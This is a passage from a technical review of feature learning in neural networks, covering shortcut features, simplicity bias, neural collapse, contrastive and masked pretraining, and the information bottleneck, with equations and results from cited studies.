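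In a second set of runs, one feature determined the label and another matched it only some of the time. The second feature's decodability stayed at or below the untrained level, and its suppression hardly changed, as the match rate rose from 10% to 80%. At 90%, the feature became slightly more decodable than before training. Conditional information predicts the lack of change up to 80%, because the second feature adds no information about the label beyond what the first provides, however closely the two correlate. The rise at 90% may come from early training, when the network has not yet learned the first feature and can still reduce the loss by using the second as a close substitute.

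Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard one, which was an exclusive-or of inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. When the easy feature was a poor guide to the label, the network relied on the hard one. Surprisingly, the network already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, even though the hard feature was more accurate.

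Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones, although a probe could still recover a single input from either group with about 80% accuracy. The network still represented the inputs to the exclusive-or but had not combined them. Hermann and Lampinen call the hard feature suppressed, but "missing" is a better description because, in a training run they traced from the start, the feature was not decodable above chance before training either.

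Neither starvation nor the information limit fully explains this preference. The easy feature, which is 80% accurate, provides 0.28 bits of information about the label. Because the two features err independently, the hard one adds another 0.36 bits. A network guided by information alone would learn both and rely more on the hard one.

Memorization is probably part of the explanation. The easy feature gave the wrong answer on about 51 of the 256 training examples, few enough for a network with hundreds of hidden units to memorize. Once the network has memorized them, no training signal is left for learning the exclusive-or.

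Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found direct signs of such memorization. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify accurately. A simple feature needs one threshold, while a complex one, which they call a slab feature, needs several because the two classes alternate in bands.

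In one dataset, a noisy simple feature could predict 95% of the labels, while any one of many complex seven-band features could predict all of them. The networks reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they must have fitted many of the simple feature's errors in ways that did not generalize. Shuffling the simple feature's values across test examples reduced accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly from the same number of examples, so the dataset was large enough.

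When the simple feature perfectly predicted the label, the networks made no use of the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature. Training solves the task in a few steps, and by then the weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), whose gradient is zero once the margin m exceeds 1, so competition does not depend on the logistic loss.

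In their image tests, they placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks' answers depended only on the digit, although one network reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Shuffling showed that the photograph did not affect the answer, but they did not use probes, which could have tested whether the representation still contained information about it. Kirichenko and colleagues later used similar images and found that a new linear classifier could decode some of the ignored halves with high accuracy. The same limitation applies to an experiment in which Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. Their network scored 100% on new images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They conclude that it never learned whiskers or outlines, but a network that had learned them and given them little weight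 could have scored the same.

### Separating predictivity from availability

Whether a feature wins evidently depends on more than how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues built a way to vary the two properties separately. They draw a label y of +1 or −1, then a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves centered on yμ_s and yμ_c, each with a variance of 1. The sign of z_i is the best guess of the label from feature i alone, and it is right with probability

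ρ_i = ½(1 + erf(μ_i/√2)),

which is the feature's predictivity. A center of μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. Next, they embed both values in a 100-number input:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and the scale factors α_s and α_c set each feature's availability. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes it more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. Nesting, which passes a feature through layers of a random network before embedding it, makes the feature less available.

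A good classifier should also make some use of an imperfect shortcut, so using it is not in itself a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They present n combinations of z_s and z_c, spread evenly over a grid, and record the answers ŷ. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, the network's reliance on the shortcut is

(1/n)(|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|).

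Reliance is 1 for a network that always follows the shortcut, −1 for one that always follows the core feature and 0 for one that follows both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

When two features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. If it was available enough, they favored it even when it was less predictive. In one test, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut in this test. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were also more biased than linear networks with the same layers. In images, a feature's size had the same effect as scale. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was given images of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, and it relied too heavily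 on whichever shape was larger. In photographs of birds, removing patches of the background or removing the background's color improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

These experiments also help interpret the strength s in the theory of gradient starvation. A feature can be strong because it predicts the label well or because it has a large scale, and Hermann and colleagues criticize this definition of strength for mixing the two.

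### What kernel theory explains

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so its eigenfunctions, which are fixed patterns of output across the data, determine what the network learns and how fast. If the loss is the squared error, the error along pattern i shrinks as e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

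Their theorem compares how sensitive the network's output pattern is to the scale of each feature. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them has the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a_i is the availability of feature i and μ_i sets its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of the two. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the less predictive feature comes out ahead once its scale is more than 1.24 times that of the other. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It relies on an approximation of the ReLU kernel and on the features varying little within each class.

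The result for linear networks is weaker than it may seem. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so changing a feature's scale just multiplies the whole output by a constant, and both sensitivities are zero. But that eigenfunction is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, which still gives more weight to the more available feature.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear model can rely heavily on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Each input has 300 numbers. One equals the label exactly, one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and is ten times larger, and the other 298 are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with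 the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even though using only the number that equals the label would have given a perfect score.

Puli and colleagues trace this reliance on the shortcut to how gradient descent behaves on separable data. It approaches the solution with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the perfect feature, it moves the output as far with a tenth of the weight. The shortcut is wrong for roughly 100 training examples, but the model can fit those using their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that using the shortcut and noise together can require smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the perfect feature. The linear networks of Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 examples and only 100 inputs, with no separate noise, which left much less room for such a solution.

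Puli and colleagues propose losses that discourage very large margins, much as spectral decoupling does. In their linear setting, if every training example has the same margin and there are more examples than input dimensions, the model must use only the perfect feature.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that controlling margins is not enough. They describe data as a set of clusters, most of it in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, such as waterbirds photographed over water. Let π be a cluster's share of the data, μ its center and V the average variance within clusters. If the centers are at right angles to one another, a linear network trained on the squared error has, for each cluster,

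eigenvalue = V + π‖μ‖²,
final weight = π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²), up to its sign.

In one example, two shortcut clusters each hold 45% of the data, two exceptional clusters each hold 5%, and all centers have length 1. With V = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the shortcut directions almost four times as fast. The final weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the imbalance persists after training converges. With V = 0.001, the final weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. The variance acts like the weight penalty in the earlier two-unit example and shrinks the weights more in directions with less data.

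As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those from the squared error, which still favor the larger clusters. Puli and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because their core feature equals the label exactly, whereas in real images, birds of the same class look different from one another.

Lim and colleagues also measured availability in real networks, as the alignment between a set of labels g and the kernel K:

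A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the overall size of the kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18 adapted to photographs of birds and of celebrities, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. The match with theory is suggestive rather than exact, since the propositions concern linear networks. Availability also does not always predict final influence. In the formulas, a large cluster with a center very close to zero has a small eigenvalue but can still end up with a large weight.

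*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers. It assumes that the loss has higher curvature along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, and concludes from this that syntax dominates the gradient. But it approximates the loss as quadratic. Under continuous gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the error in each direction shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. The derivation therefore explains why a network would learn meaning later, but not why learning syntax would prevent it from learning meaning.

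### When the harder feature survives

Competition should largely disappear when each feature has its own label. If a network must report both color and shape, knowing the color does not reduce the error on the shape output, so shape keeps its full signal, in Song and colleagues' terms. This fits an earlier result from Lampinen and colleagues. Their networks had separate outputs and learned to compute the parity of four inputs perfectly, though they represented it weakly. Four-input parity is at least as hard as the exclusive-or that lost out to an easier feature when the two shared a label. Separate labels can therefore keep a feature from going missing, but it may still be represented weakly.

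A harder feature should also survive when the easy one leaves many errors. Suppose the easy feature has predictivity p and the network has fitted it as well as possible under the logistic loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit then has magnitude 1 − p on examples the feature gets right and p on examples it gets wrong. The average magnitude over all examples is 2p(1 − p).

| Predictivity of the easy feature | Average training signal left | Uncertainty left about a two-class label (bits) |
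|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Hermann and Lampinen followed one such case during training, with an easy feature at 0.65 and the exclusive-or at 0.90. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, it relied less on the easy one, which also became less decodable. Learning an easy feature first therefore doesn't always keep a network from learning and relying on a harder one later.

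The signal in the table lasts only until the network memorizes the exceptions. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that fitting noise can interfere with learning a rule even when the data contain no shortcut. The harder feature is most likely to be learned when the exceptions are so numerous and varied that memorizing them takes longer than learning the feature.

Broad pretraining data meet these conditions better than a two-class dataset. With a thousand equally common classes, the label carries almost 10 bits of information, and a color feature with ten values can supply at most 3.3 of them. Color therefore leaves most of the label unexplained, and the network must learn something else to predict the rest. Data with several different labels for each image, or several different questions about each text, should be even closer to the case of separate outputs.

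But broad training does not ensure that a network learns a particular hard feature if a rich, easy one can predict the same labels. Networks trained on ImageNet classify mostly by texture, although people classify solid objects by shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, which such a network might call an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. A texture feature with thousands of possible values can separate many classes, so shape helps only when textures coincide. Whether the network learns shape depends on the number of training examples in which texture gives the wrong answer, and a very large dataset can still contain few of those.

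## How the pretraining objective decides which features are kept

A network can learn during pretraining by predicting class labels, matching two altered copies of the same photograph, or filling in hidden parts of an image or text. The pretraining objective determines which differences between inputs affect the loss, and therefore which features the network can drop without raising the loss.

### Class separation in supervised networks

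For a given label, cross-entropy is a convex function of the classifier's scores, and the scores depend linearly on the final representation. The loss at the average of several representations therefore never exceeds the average of their losses. Suppose the labels include "dog" but no breeds. Giving every dog the average dog representation would lower the mean loss on dogs or leave it unchanged. Representing the difference between a terrier and a spaniel therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and can raise it if the classifier's weights respond to that difference.

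A network that keeps training after it has fitted all its training examples tends towards neural collapse, a state that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. The representations of all training examples in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. At that limit, terriers and spaniels that share the label "dog" in the training set have identical representations, so no probe could separate them.

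Most networks stop short of this limit, but some get much closer than others. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured how close with an index of class separation:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total.

Here d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images. Distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the images' representations. The index is 0 if images of the same class are, on average, as far apart as any two images, and 1 under complete collapse.

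The experiment used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy. Among the alternatives, label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, the logit penalty keeps the output scores small, and cosine softmax uses only the angle between the representation and each class's weights. One test froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on eight other datasets, including foods, birds, cars and flowers. A separate test fine-tuned the full networks on the same datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the losses.

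| Pretraining loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Frozen, average of eight | Frozen, cars only | Fine-tuned, average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 74.6 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 65.8 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
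| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 48.3 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Every alternative except squared error significantly improved ImageNet accuracy, and every alternative made the frozen features worse on average. Across the nine losses, class separation and frozen accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature τ of cosine softmax. The loss divides each cosine by τ before computing probabilities. Take an image whose representation has a cosine of 0.5 with the right class and 0 with the other 999. At τ = 0.01 the right class already gets a probability of almost 1, so the network can leave the representations within a class spread out. At τ = 0.08 the right class gets only 0.34, and the network must bring the cosine close to 1 to raise that probability to almost 1. Any part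 of the representation that does not point towards the class lowers the cosine, including whatever distinguishes a terrier from a spaniel.

The results fit this reasoning. Raising τ from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars with frozen features fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Networks with the same pretraining accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their features work for another task.

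Tightly clustered classes help if the downstream task has the same classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifiers and trained new ones on 40,000 images, the networks with greater class separation recovered more of their accuracy. Networks with greater separation did slightly better on only one of the eight transfer datasets, a set of cat and dog breeds. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe the more separated representations as overfit to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

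The damage is also confined to the later layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations for roughly the first two thirds of their layers and diverged only after that. The later layers change substantially during fine-tuning, which probably explains the last column of the table. With frozen features, squared error trailed softmax by 45 points on cars, but after fine-tuning both reached about 91%. The one clear exception was SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% after fine-tuning and ordinary softmax reached 63.4%. That difference accounts for most of the gap between their averages.

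### Protecting differences within a class

If the layers nearest the loss lose the most information, one remedy is to add extra layers there for pretraining and discard them afterwards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, did this with a projector, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, placed between the representation and the classifier. To make transfer difficult, they split ImageNet into 652 classes, mostly living things, for pretraining and 348 classes of man-made objects, such as tools, for evaluation. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features of an ordinary supervised network reached 55.9% accuracy on the man-made objects. When the network was pretrained with the projector, accuracy rose to 63.1%, and the features varied more within each class.

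Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on earlier stages of the networks. In the ordinary supervised network, accuracy on the new classes rose through the fourth of five stages and then dropped. With the projector, it rose through all five. The network with the projector still loses information that isn't needed to predict the pretraining labels, but it does so in the projector layers, which are discarded after pretraining.

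At least in this test, having a projector mattered more than whether the network had seen labels. Researchers had credited the better transfer of label-free methods to the absence of labels or to the form of their losses. But BYOL, one of these methods, also includes a projector by design. It reached 62.3% on the man-made objects, and only 39.0% when Wang and colleagues removed the projector. The supervised network with a projector reached 64.1% after equally long pretraining, and even the ordinary supervised network beat BYOL in the first four stages.

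Another remedy is to change the loss so that a class need not form a single cluster. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring*, propose a method called LOOK, short for leave-one-out k-nearest-neighbor classification. It predicts an image's class from the k training images with the most similar representations, leaving out the image itself. For image i, with representation z_i and label y_i, the loss is

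L_i = −log [ Σ_{j near i, y_j = y_i} e^(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{j near i} e^(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) ],

where both sums run over the k nearest neighbors. Images outside this neighborhood have no effect. ImageNet's "football helmet" class, for example, contains both pictures of helmets alone and pictures of matches in which players wear them. Cross-entropy pulls all of them together, whereas LOOK can leave them in two groups, provided that most neighbors in each group have the right label. Feng and colleagues reduced k from 400 to 40 during training so that groups that had formed would not merge again.

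On nine downstream datasets, linear classifiers on LOOK's frozen features averaged 78.6%, compared with 67.6% for cross-entropy with the same training length and augmentation. On cars the gain was 25 points. After full fine-tuning, the average advantage shrank to 0.7 points, much as it did in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. LOOK also adds an MLP after the encoder to speed up training, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the MLP could account for part of the gain with frozen features.

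Neither remedy creates a reason to learn features that have nothing to do with the labels. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analyze this limit in a network with one hidden layer after a single step of gradient descent. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the step adds a component to the features that depends on a new input x only through βᵀx, where

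β = (1/n) Xᵀy.

X contains the n training inputs and y their labels, so β points along the difference between the two classes. If two new inputs have the same value of βᵀx, the learned component is the same for both, and only the random starting weights distinguish them. Two unseen classes separate well if they fall on opposite sides of the old boundary and poorly if they fall on the same side. In tests on image datasets, adding training classes related to the unseen ones made the unseen classes cluster better, but adding unrelated classes did not. This limit appears after one gradient step, which is too short for neural collapse, so it applies from the start of training.

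### How contrastive learning selects features

Contrastive learning uses no labels. For each image, the software produces two random variations, or augmentations, for example by cropping it or shifting its colors. The network must match these two copies, a positive pair, while telling them apart from copies of other images, the negatives. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, study the most common loss for this task, InfoNCE:

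L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ_i e^(s_i/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two copies of the image, s_i is the image's similarity to negative i, and τ is again a temperature.

The augmentations determine which features can help the network match two copies of the same image. If they crop a red triangle but leave its color alone, color is a reliable clue for finding the other copy. If they shift colors at random, the other copy may be green, and a network that represents color makes the two copies less similar, which raises its loss. Strong color shifts during pretraining therefore discourage the network from representing color, which a later task, such as sorting ripe fruit from unripe, may need.

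The negatives also matter, because color distinguishes an image only from negatives of a different color. Suppose a network has learned only color and has placed ten colors as far apart as possible, so that the cosine between any two is −1/9. Of 250 random negatives, about 25 have the same color as the image. Each negative contributes to the training signal in proportion to e^(s_i/τ). At τ = 0.5, the 225 negatives of other colors contribute about half of the total, so much of the signal still goes into separating colors. At τ = 0.05, nearly all of it comes from the same-colored negatives, which the network can separate only by shape or texture.

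Robinson and colleagues tested this on Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen's images of colored, textured shapes. They trained 33 networks with different temperatures and different proportions of hard negatives, meaning negatives that the network currently represents as similar to the image. Probes decoded color well but shape and texture badly when the temperature was high or the negatives were easy. Lowering the temperature or using harder negatives made shape and texture easier to decode and color harder. The loss was a poor guide to quality, since networks with a lower loss had lower errors on color but higher errors on shape and texture.

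Hard negatives help the network represent shape but can harm how it represents color. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the image, its partner and all the negatives share a feature, then any network that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature completely. InfoNCE is lowest when the network spreads the images it compares evenly over the whole sphere of possible directions. If it compares red images only with red ones, the red images should fill the sphere. Blue images compared only with blue ones should fill it too, so an image's position gives no information about its color.

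There is also a proof that suppression can occur with ordinary negatives. If each of several features could fill the sphere by itself, a network that represents one and drops another can reach the same minimum loss as a network that keeps the dropped one. This is a strong assumption, since a feature with only ten values, such as ten colors, cannot fill a sphere. But the proof shows that a network can suppress features even when optimization fully minimizes the loss.

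Their remedy, implicit feature modification, avoids having to choose between easy and hard comparisons. It lowers the similarity of the positive pair by a fixed amount ε, raises that of every negative pair by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. This amounts to removing part of whatever the network currently uses to tell the images apart. On Trifeature, it improved the representation of color, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on photographs were smaller, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting.

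### Which of the permitted solutions training reaches

If some minima of the loss keep a feature and others drop it, something besides the loss must determine which minimum training reaches. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, propose that this is gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions, and they model simplicity as small weights. Their theory uses a linear network and inputs with a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and irrelevant features such as the background.

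Supervised contrastive learning treats all images of a class as positive pairs. Every minimum-loss solution gives all training images of a class the same representation, but this collapse need not extend to new images, where it would matter for transfer. Some of these solutions still separate new images of fluffy dogs from those of smooth ones almost perfectly, because a network with many more inputs than examples can merge the training images by fitting their noise. The minimum-loss solution with the smallest weights, however, does not respond to fluffiness at all.

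In practice, Xue and colleagues also observed collapse on new data, though only late in training. They grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 broad ones and trained a ResNet-18 on the broad labels. A linear probe for the original 100 classes improved for about 200 epochs and then got worse, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell. Kleinman and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their network trained to tell odd class numbers from even ones, so the loss of learned detail is not specific to one objective.

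Without labels, pretraining can lose the class feature itself. For embeddings with p outputs, where p is no larger than the number of features K, the theorem involves ranking the features by their variance across the data, together with a constant entry of 1 that can also take up an output. The smallest-weight solution drops the class feature if it is not among the p largest entries. Suppose there are three outputs and the variances are 1 for fluffiness, 0.81 for the background and 0.64 for dog versus cat. The constant, fluffiness and the background fill the three outputs, so the network cannot tell dogs from cats. If the background's variance fell to 0.49, dog versus cat would take its place.

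A fourth output would remove the conflict. To test this on real networks, Xue and colleagues added random bits to photographs as an extra input channel, which gives contrastive learning an easy but useless way to recognize each image. On CIFAR-100, the widest network they list scored 38.5% on the 100 classes and the narrowest scored 11.7%. They used the width of the whole network as their measure of embedding size, so the wider networks also had more capacity in every other layer.

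A larger embedding does not always help. Xue and colleagues prove that if the augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but exactly preserve a rich irrelevant feature, the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature at any embedding size. This happens when the irrelevant details vary so much that each image has its own. Keeping the class feature then requires an augmentation that disrupts those details.

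Combining the labeled and label-free losses can offset the faults of both, since labels protect the class feature and matching individual images protects differences within the class. On CIFAR-100 with random bits, the labeled loss gave 61.1% accuracy on the broad classes and 28.1% on the original ones, the label-free loss gave 52.3% and 34.1%, and a weighted sum of the two gave 63.9% and 35.7%. The proofs depend on the smallest-weight solution, and researchers have not settled whether gradient descent finds it for this kind of loss.

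### Predicting the input itself

Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in from the rest. The limit that Song and colleagues derived for labels suggests why this should preserve more features than training on labels. With a thousand classes, a label carries at most about 10 bits of information, shared among all the features, whereas a hidden patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 768 color values. Predicting those values well requires information about color, edges, texture and position.

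The choice of target still affects which features the encoder keeps. *PoseBench* (2026) explains that MAE predicts raw pixels, which forces the encoder to retain fine spatial detail. BEiT instead predicts a code for each patch from a separately trained vocabulary, giving up some of that detail for a more abstract target. But squared pixel error counts every pixel equally, so the small mark that distinguishes two species of bird contributes far less to the error than the sky behind them.

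Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, give a theoretical case for masking. In their model, each class has two features that identify it, as headlights and wheels both identify a car. Most images show both clearly, but a fraction μ show mainly one. A supervised network can classify most images from one feature, and its random starting weights determine which one it learns. It then misclassifies the images that mainly show the other feature, which are about μ/2 of all images.

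Under masking, each feature ends up with at least one encoder filter that detects it. After fine-tuning, the network classifies nearly all new images correctly, whichever feature they show. The proof covers a shallow convolutional encoder pretrained to predict either the pixels or a second network's features.

But the theorem's assumptions exclude the hardest cases. It assumes that all features have the same strength, so a strong feature cannot crowd out a weak one. It also assumes that the pretraining and downstream data come from the same distribution, so the downstream task never needs a feature that was missing from pretraining. In the paper's experiments, masked pretraining raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.2% to 78.0%, and on a smaller set of photographs from 87.5% to 91.1%. These accuracies were measured after fine-tuning, so they support masking as a starting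 point but do not show which features the encoder held before fine-tuning.

### Compression and the information bottleneck

Language models also learn by predicting their input, since the target is the next token (a word or word fragment) of the text. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* that this training is lossy compression. It discards some of the information in the text, much as making an MP3 file discards sounds that listeners can't hear.

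The argument builds on the information bottleneck, a principle from Tishby and colleagues. For an input X, a target Y and a representation Z, the ideal representation minimizes

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z).

The first term is the information that Z keeps about the input, the second is the information it has about the target, and β sets how much input information Z can keep in exchange for each bit about the target. If Y is an object's color and shape is independent of color, the ideal Z contains no information about shape. By this standard, a network should suppress unused features, even though this hurts performance on a later task that needs shape.

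Researchers disagree about whether networks approach this ideal. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a late compression phase, but Saxe and colleagues traced much of it to the activation function. According to Conklin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Goldfeld and others found that good generalization does not require compression. These studies used small networks, while Conklin and colleagues examined OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish copies saved during training.

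To estimate information at this scale, they compared each representation with random directions, assigned it mostly to the closest ones, and measured how widely the assignments spread. Information about a token is how much this spread shrinks when the token is known. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the current and following tokens first rose together. Then, for most of training, information about the current token slowly fell while information about the following tokens held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not achieve this compression.

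Across 47 publicly available models, the ratio of output to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. Models that had discarded more input information tended to do better on tasks other than their training task. This is compatible with the suppression account because predicting text from the whole internet draws on facts, grammar and reasoning, so the information that helps with the next token overlaps heavily with what the benchmarks test. A narrow label such as an object's color has no such overlap with shape. The models also differ in data and training recipe, so the correlation does not establish that compression causes the better scores.

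The figures for total information also don't show which features survive. In the same comparison, information about which of two answers people prefer correlated with benchmark scores at 0.76, more strongly than the compression ratio did. When Conklin and colleagues took three or four tokens of context into account, information about the following text fell along with information about the preceding text, so the late phase also removed some information relevant to prediction. Their estimate depends on how much smoothing is applied, much as the older ones depended on the choice of bins. It measures how spread out the representations are, so a linear probe might still decode a feature whose estimated information has fallen.

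Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed Bottlenecking*, apply the principle directly to transfer. They work with graph neural networks, which process structures such as molecules as sets of connected points. If pretraining compresses for its own task, they argue, it discards information before anyone knows what the downstream task needs. Their method therefore postpones compression to fine-tuning:

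pretraining loss = contrastive loss − α I(X; Z),

fine-tuning loss = classification loss + β I(X; Z).

Nobody can exactly compute I(X; Z), the mutual information between the molecule X and its representation Z, for such a network. But the better a decoder can reconstruct the molecule from Z, the more information Z must contain about it, so the method also trains a decoder to reconstruct the atoms and bonds during pretraining. In effect, this adds an input-prediction objective to a contrastive one.

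Zhao and colleagues report that the method is effective on chemical and biological tasks. Their theorem still depends on the disputed premise, because it takes the compression phase from earlier work on other networks instead of deriving it. The existing methods they list for comparison give little sign that one family of objectives keeps more of the features that molecular tasks need. On eight tasks of predicting molecular properties, networks without pretraining had an average AUROC of 67.0%. The best reconstruction method listed, GraphMAE, reached 73.7%, and a contrastive method, GraphLoG, reached 73.4%.

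### What current encoders retain

Comparisons of published image encoders are hard to interpret because their developers used different data as well as different objectives. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with two widely used objectives, CLIP and DINO, using the same architecture, images and settings. CLIP learns to match an image with its caption, and DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, without text. The two encoders reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's representations captured object categories and text in the image better, while DINO's responded more to colors and styles. When each encoder processed the images for a model that answers questions about them, CLIP did better on questions that involve reading, and DINO did slightly better on those that depend mainly on visual detail.

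This agrees with what each loss rewards. Captions usually name objects and often repeat visible words, but rarely describe the exact shade of a wall. Two crops of one photograph often share that shade, so the shade helps to match them.

However, the type of objective does not alone determine which features an encoder keeps. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) compares a supervised encoder, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Only CLIP and DINOv3 kept text-related information in their final layers, even though DINOv2 and DINOv3 both learn without labels. DINOv3 adds a loss term that stabilizes local detail, which may explain the difference, but these encoders also differ in their training data.

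*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses linear probes on frozen encoders to detect attempts to fool face recognition, for instance with a printed photograph. The encoder MSN, which is trained to match heavily masked images to learned prototypes, performed near chance. MSN only has to identify the right prototype from a few visible patches, so its loss does little to preserve the fine surface texture that might separate skin from paper. This explanation is a guess, because a linear probe could also perform near chance if the encoder kept that texture in nonlinear form.

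Natural photographs also make probe results harder to interpret, because features in them are correlated. A probe may predict a banana's color correctly by using features that identify the object as a banana. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) addresses this by testing probes on kinds of objects absent from their training data, and by removing the visible color from images. Color was less decodable from the altered images, so the probes had relied at least partly on visible color.

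The layer tested can matter as much as the objective. In the mental-rotation study, all the encoders retained text-related information in earlier layers, even those that had lost it by the final layer. Kornblith and colleagues' supervised networks likewise differed mainly in their last layers. A task that fails using a network's final layer may therefore succeed using an earlier one, with the weights unchanged.

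## Why a network can miss features even when its pretraining data include the target task

Pretraining may omit features that its own task does not need, and Yang and colleagues argue that adding the later task to the pretraining data may not be enough to fix this. In their account, a network stops learning new features once it has encoded similar ones that compete with them, a limit they call an "information saturation bottleneck". The idea is close to gradient starvation, but the claim is stronger because the pretraining data include examples on which the neglected feature is the one that works.

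### The argument from mixtures

Suppose the pretraining data are a mixture of k tasks with distributions P₁ to P_k:

P_mix = λ₁P₁ + … + λ_kP_k,

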